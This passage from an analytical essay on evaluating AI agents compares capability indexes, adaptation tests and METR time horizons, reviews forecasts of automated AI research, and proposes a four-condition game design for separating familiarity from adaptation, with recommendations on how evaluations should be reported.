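| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | – | 164 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | – | About equal to GPT-6.2 Astra | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | – | About equal to Fable 5.2 | 65% |

GPT-6 Astra is the only model here with a score on every test, so nobody can calculate a meaningful correlation.

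The two tests of adaptation rank Sol, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in the same order. That is mildly encouraging, but two unrelated rankings of three models would agree one time in six.

The index poorly predicts performance on Epoch's own work tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Fable 5.1 on the index, but their work scored the same. In Hong's results, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, but Fable 5.2's work scored 17 points higher.

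ARC-AGI-3 and the work tasks rank Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the same order when the models use the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3. With memory features, GPT-6.2 Astra scores slightly higher on ARC-AGI-3, but both scores are so close to 100% that the difference is unlikely to mean much.

An average can also hide differences between skills that a forecaster needs to know about. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch's index but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, by 164 to 167. The overall order also changes under a different general index. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Fable 5.1 five points above GPT-6 Astra, which tied with the older Sol at 61.

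From Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness rose eightfold, while the score on Artificial Analysis' index didn't rise. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an increase from 65.7% to 72.6%, with each task taking about half as long. The improvement was therefore much larger on unfamiliar games than on familiar kinds of work. There is no direct comparison with occupational tasks because OpenAI reported no GDPval result for the new model, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out.

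### Tasks that take a week

METR's time horizon, which gives full credit for domain knowledge, has the best-known forecasting record. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's account of them. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

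If that rate continued, the horizon would grow about tenfold each year. A horizon of one work week (40 hours) would reach one work month (167 hours) in about seven months and one work year (2,000 hours) in about 20 months.

So far, people who extrapolated this trend have tended to guess too low. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, Cotra (2026) considered this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. A horizon of one work week in November matches her 80th percentile.

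AI can improve by different amounts with each doubling of its time horizon, even if the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to distrust trends that start in the 2-to-30-minute range. It matters less for recent models, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time beyond 30 minutes.

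A more serious problem is that the horizon is measured mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at designing evaluations, though. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A design can presumably meet that bar without being useful to METR's staff.

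These results favour the coverage argument, because progress is fastest where checking is easy. They also show that a week-long horizon isn't enough to predict when AI will do a researcher's whole job.

### Forecasting automated research

The published forecasts with the shortest timelines now come from evidence about AI companies themselves. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check only part of METR's case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

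The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, changed its forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. That is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

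Their methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Filter the project's full model to match the estimated 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
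| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The methods aren't independent, and METR's report was the biggest single influence on the forecast. The project's record is also a reason for caution. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive model implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. That forecast was too slow, but a model that was so far off once could be wrong in the other direction next time.

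None of these methods uses a score for adapting to unfamiliar games. Research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and experiments, is closer to judgment. Automated researchers might also remove the need to train models separately for each occupation, which would avoid Patel's objection, but the forecast doesn't show that they would succeed.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reaches a similar date using a different measure, how badly a model predicts text. According to Huxiu, he thinks deep learning research could accelerate like an avalanche around 2027. Lower scores are better on his measure. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Abilities that transformed mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8, and he expects another possible jump between 0.68 and 0.70. Predicting text well takes both knowledge and reasoning, so the measure doesn't favour either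 side of the dispute. It is hard to use outside OpenAI because different companies' figures aren't comparable.

OpenAI's official target for an automated AI researcher is later, March 2028, according to its September report *Research acceleration* (2026). In it, OpenAI announced that it already had a "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

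### Twelve minutes or a week?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) objects that such forecasts don't match how AI performs inside the companies that build it. He compares extrapolated time horizons with OpenAI and Google data on the tasks agents do at those companies, using an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. A conversion from Epoch's index gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 1. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

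When he compares estimates for the same models, the gaps shrink to factors of 33 and 41. These smaller gaps are more believable because a 50% horizon of one work week would usually correspond to an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are over 110 times both companies' figures.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report with the same main title as the September one, OpenAI also acknowledges that its coding agents still perform unevenly. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. According to OpenAI figures reported by Huxiu, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in March and 46% in October.

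These figures suggest that the 50% horizon inside OpenAI was roughly two hours in October. That is far below a work week, but it may be growing almost as fast as METR's measure. If success falls with task length as steeply as it usually did in Kwa and colleagues' tests, the rise from 23% to 46% implies that the horizon grew about 3.4-fold in seven months, doubling roughly every four. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success between June and October. Both findings could be true if agents are getting better at long tasks while still failing unpredictably at short ones. Employees may also have started giving agents harder work.

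The rate of growth matters more than the gap for a long-range forecast. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would delay any milestone by about 18 months. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam thinks it is, the delay could be much longer.

Naam lists three replies from critics:

- *Epoch's index may not be the best measure to convert into time horizons.* This is a good reason to doubt the 26.7 hours, particularly since METR warned that its older task suite couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It doesn't explain why agents failed so many of OpenAI's own tasks.
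- *Anthropic may be far ahead.* Public models don't suggest this, since Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had similar scores on Epoch's index. Anthropic's unreleased models might be further ahead, but the redactions make this hard to check. Naam's data comes from OpenAI and Google, whereas the AI Futures forecast relies heavily on Anthropic.
- *Some of the tasks may be impossible.* This could matter a lot at 80% success. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80%. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at all.

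Local knowledge may explain much of the rest. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to work on its code as the code's maintainers did. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own researchers would need, that difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. The remaining gap could come from vague instructions and work that is hard to check.

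Low reliability also doesn't rule out faster research, because a researcher can start several agents, check the results and discard the failures. OpenAI says its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, 2026). In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was one task with an easily measured result, but it shows how a model can speed up research without working alone.

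Naam's figures are therefore a better guide to when companies can leave agents unsupervised than to how fast AI research will advance.

### Which measure to use

For documented occupations, tests of competence in the particular field forecast autonomous AI better than general indexes do. The general indexes didn't predict how well models would do Epoch's work, and a very large gain on ARC-AGI-3 came with only modest gains elsewhere. The field tests will probably still overestimate how well AI can do jobs that depend on local knowledge.

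Adaptation tests may give better early warning that models have gained a new kind of ability. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that the foundation's original puzzles stayed hard for language models until late 2024, even as those models improved on other benchmarks. Scores then jumped with OpenAI's first reasoning models, and much more useful coding agents followed in 2025. This is an impressive case, but it is a single one, chosen by the people who made the test. A specialized competition entry also scored 53.5% on the puzzles in 2024 without becoming a generally useful agent, so a high score is a warning only if it comes from a general-purpose model.

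Current adaptation tests are too short to show how an agent would handle a new job, or an old one whose conditions keep changing. The most useful evidence would come from putting agents in unfamiliar workplaces for several months, correcting them as a manager would correct a new employee, and measuring how quickly they stopped needing correction. Such a test could also settle much of the disagreement between Patel and people who expect training data to cover most work. If agents learned a workplace's local knowledge quickly, companies would no longer have to train them for each small task.

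## How should evaluators report the two?

Evaluators don't have to choose between deployable competence and adaptation, because one study can measure both. It needs two games of equal difficulty, one that the agent's training data covers in detail and one that nobody has written about. The agent plays each game with and without a manual, which makes four conditions. These scores are invented:

| | Without a manual | With a manual | Gain from the manual |
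|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar game | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar game | 20 | 48 | 28 |
| Familiarity gap | 40 | 14 | |

The score of 60 on the familiar game measures how well the agent would perform if deployed in a documented domain, while the 20 on the unfamiliar game measures adaptation, since the agent has to work out the rules by playing. The manual adds only 2 points in the familiar game, presumably because the agent already knew most of its contents, but it adds 28 in the unfamiliar game. This shrinks the gap between the games from 40 points to 14, so about two-thirds of the advantage on the familiar game came from knowledge that the agent could get by reading.

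### The remaining 14 points

Some of the remaining gap could come from strategy, since a manual usually gives the rules, whereas training data also includes years of advice on how to win. The agent may also be worse at applying rules it has just read than rules it saw thousands of times in training. *CL-bench* (2026) tested models on tasks that require new knowledge from a supplied text, and the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. Memories of similar games could also mislead the agent. Part of the gap could be chance. If each score is the percentage of 100 attempts that the agent won, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gap runs from about 0 to 28 points.

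The unfamiliar game may also just be harder. The evaluator can check this only by testing people who are new to both games, because experienced Pokémon players would find Pokémon easy whatever its real difficulty. The evaluator should assign each person to one game at random, since anyone who played both could carry over what they learned. If these newcomers average 50 on Pokémon and 36 on the unfamiliar game, some of the agent's gap probably has nothing to do with what it has read. Subtracting 14 points from the agent's gap wouldn't be a reliable correction, because a maze that slows people down may be trivial for an agent that can write code. It would be better to adjust the unfamiliar game and test again.

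Another way to match difficulty is to alter a familiar task and leave everything else the same. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to recover scientific laws from a few observations, using both real laws and altered versions with the same inputs and outputs. Nine models recovered an average of 58.6% of the classic laws exactly, but none of the altered versions. Familiarity probably explains much of this difference. However, the models also did better on real laws than on altered ones (21.3% against 8.9%) when the laws came from papers published after their training data ended. The models couldn't have memorized these laws, so the alterations may have made the laws harder to find.

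### Studies that ran half the design

In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) ran the familiar half with 25 famous text adventures from the 1980s. Official hint booklets raised GPT-5's average progress from 37.8% to 70.0%, far more than the 2-point gain in the invented example. In *Cards Against Contamination*, Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) found Zork, one of the best known of these games, in a public collection of training text. A model can evidently train on a game without remembering how to solve it, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a manual is useless for a famous game.

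*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested models on unfamiliar tasks, using 70 new text games. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of them without the rules and 69 when given a short description of the rules that left out strategy. Nearly all of its difficulty was in finding out how the games worked.

Other models can't use the rules even when they have them. *Witness* (Ning, Liu et al., 2026) used puzzles in which hidden rules restrict the path a player can draw across a grid. It compared a card stating the rules with general advice of the same length, so a longer prompt alone couldn't explain the result. The rules raised Claude Opus 5's score from 63.6 to 97.8, but Qwen3.8-27B's only from 9.1 to 10.1. Testing Qwen3.8-27B on an equally hard familiar game would help show whether it is bad at using new rules or bad at this kind of puzzle in general. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025)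 used a simpler check, in which the model must carry out a list of actions in order. Success correlated strongly (0.83) with progress in the text adventures tested.

Seeing recent turns can sometimes make up for not having the rules. In *Gym-V* (2026), an agent that could see its last few turns but not the rules did almost as well at the number puzzle 2048 as one that had both. The rules still helped in Sokoban, where a bad push can be impossible to undo.

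Evaluators also need to check that the agent reads the reference material it is given. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents design machine-learning methods with and without a folder of relevant papers and code. The folder improved the result in 20 of 36 comparisons and worsened it in 15, but the agents had opened only 5.4% of the references. We can therefore infer little about how useful the papers would be to an agent that read them.

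### Should looked-up knowledge count the same?

In the example, the agent scores 60 from memory in one game and 48 with a manual in the other. Some philosophers would treat both kinds of knowledge as the agent's own. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that a person's environment can be an active part of their thinking. Their main example, as the philosopher Brie Gertler explains, is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps information in a notebook instead of memorizing it. They think some of Otto's beliefs are in the notebook. By the same reasoning, an agent that always has a manual at hand knows what is in it.

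An agent that has to look facts up does take more time and money than one that already knows them, though. If it needs 300 facts and each search takes 20 seconds, it spends 100 minutes searching. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the acceptable amount of searching depends on the use, because a casual chat needs a quick answer while legal research has to be exhaustive.

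Stored knowledge can also go out of date without the agent noticing. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) let agents use a tool successfully, then changed how it worked without telling them. In one case, they renamed a calendar's "attendees" field "guests". The agent used the old name, the calendar saved the event without participants, and the agent reported success. In tests where the documentation didn't fully explain the tool, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time, those with current experience 100% and those with outdated experience 23%. Experienced agents checked the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. Their experience was in conversation history or notes, not in their weights, but knowledge from training could plausibly cause the same overconfidence.

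Knowledge that an agent looks up isn't always more reliable than what it already knows. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, found that web search improved forecasts about sports and the economy but often didn't help forecasts about politics and science, or made them worse.

An agent also has to notice when it needs to look something up. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on well-known facts and recent news. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and almost never for the well-known facts. Mistral Small searched for only 39 of 191 news questions, although it got 38 of those 39 right. Even the two best searchers did worse when a question had no clue such as "recent" or a date, so they were partly responding to the wording.

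Knowing what to search for takes knowledge too. The education writer E. D. Hirsch made this argument about schools in *'You Can Always Look It Up' ... Or Can You?* (2000). He describes children who looked up words in a dictionary and then wrote sentences such as "Mrs. Morrow stimulated the soup." He also cites research in which experts learned more than beginners from looking things up, because they had less to take in at once. Search agents depend heavily on finding the right source. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined 366 questions for which some agents found the key evidence and others didn't. Those that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. But the study can't separate skill at searching from knowledge of the subject.

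When evaluators measure how competent an agent will be in deployment, both kinds of knowledge should count if the agent will have the same sources there. Evaluators should still report the two separately, because they fail in different ways. Putting a manual in the prompt is also a different condition from giving the agent web access, because with web access the agent has to find the manual first.

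### Matching the measure to the decision

A company choosing an agent for a known job should test it on samples of that job, with the documents and tools it will have there. The company has no reason to subtract what the agent already knows. The company should also change something partway through the test, such as a form or a supplier's terms, to see whether the agent notices. Xu and colleagues found that having agents check the result of each action worked but more than doubled the number of model calls.

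Evaluators should normally count prior knowledge when they judge whether a model has reached a safety threshold, the level of capability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. Harm depends on what the model can do, however it learned to do it. If a model can break into a hospital's network, the patients are in the same danger whether it memorized the method or invented it, so subtracting the memorized part would make the model look safer than it is. Leaked answers to an artificial hacking exercise shouldn't count, because they wouldn't help with a real network.

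The score with a manual also matters for safety. Suppose a developer removes dangerous documents from a model's training data, and the model then scores 20 on a dangerous task but 48 when given the documents. The developer should compare 48 with the threshold, because an attacker could supply the documents too. The usual way of counting knowledge doesn't apply to a threshold for inventing a kind of attack that no source describes. Testing that requires unfamiliar problems, although the model should keep all its knowledge while working on them.

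For the reasons Chollet gives, anyone who claims that a system has general intelligence needs to show that it performs well on unfamiliar tasks without a manual, and on more than one kind of task.

Forecasters can learn the most by tracking all four conditions over successive models, perhaps alongside a profile of each task's demands, as in ADeLe. The score on the unfamiliar game with a manual is especially relevant to Patel's argument about training costs. If it rises to match the score on the familiar game, a laboratory could give an agent written instructions for reading the lab's slides instead of paying to train it.

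### What a report should state

A report of an agent's score should state:

- the construct it is meant to measure, and the decision it is meant to inform
- how much the model has probably read about the task, with evidence such as publication dates, copies in public training data or a familiarity quiz
- everything the agent received, including manuals, hints, tools, web access and memory, and whether it used them
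- who the human comparators were, what they already knew and what help they had
- both the level of performance and the rate of improvement, since different models led on these in Learn2Play Bench

Evaluators should take particular care with the harness, because Claude Opus 5 scored 11 on Ning and colleagues' private games with a minimal harness, 31 with the standard one and 68 with one that let it run code.

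As with ARC-AGI-3, "humans can do it" may not mean that a typical person can. Each of Battleday and colleagues' games was beaten on a first attempt by at least one person, but the players were mostly people who enjoy puzzles.

### What the remedies cost

The four-condition design is expensive. Playing ten familiar and ten unfamiliar games, each ten times with a manual and ten times without, takes 400 runs. At $100 per run, roughly what Hu paid for a few hours of Pokémon, that would cost $40,000 before paying any human players. People who know nothing about a famous game may also be hard to find, and they may differ from other players in ways that affect their scores.

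Agents with web access can find leaked answers during a test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found in *Search-Time Data Contamination* that Perplexity's search agents retrieved copies of the test with answers for about 3% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. Blocking the site that hosted the copies lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%. Evaluators can block sites or exclude recent pages, and Han and colleagues recommend reporting such measures with the score. But other sites may host copies, and excluding recent pages also removes legitimate information.

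Publishing an unfamiliar test lets outsiders check it but also makes it familiar. Alrashed and colleagues compromise by publishing the engine of their card game and keeping the test cards secret. They can replace the cards if they leak, and they say this keeps results comparable over time. But in their own tests, against an opponent with the same settings, Qwen3-235B won about 33% of its games with the private cards and 19% with a public set. A new set of cards could therefore make an unchanged model look better or worse, so evaluators would need to run older models on the new set too.

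Secrecy also doesn't stop developers from training on similar games. In Alrashed and colleagues' experiment, 2,000 examples of expert play raised a small model's win rate from 16% to 30%. But not all such gains are contamination. Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 public puzzle games, and its score on private games with different rules rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It also improved by an average of 4.1 points on four outside tests of skills such as breaking ciphers and designing experiments. Training on unfamiliar games can evidently make a model somewhat better at adapting while also making the next games more familiar.
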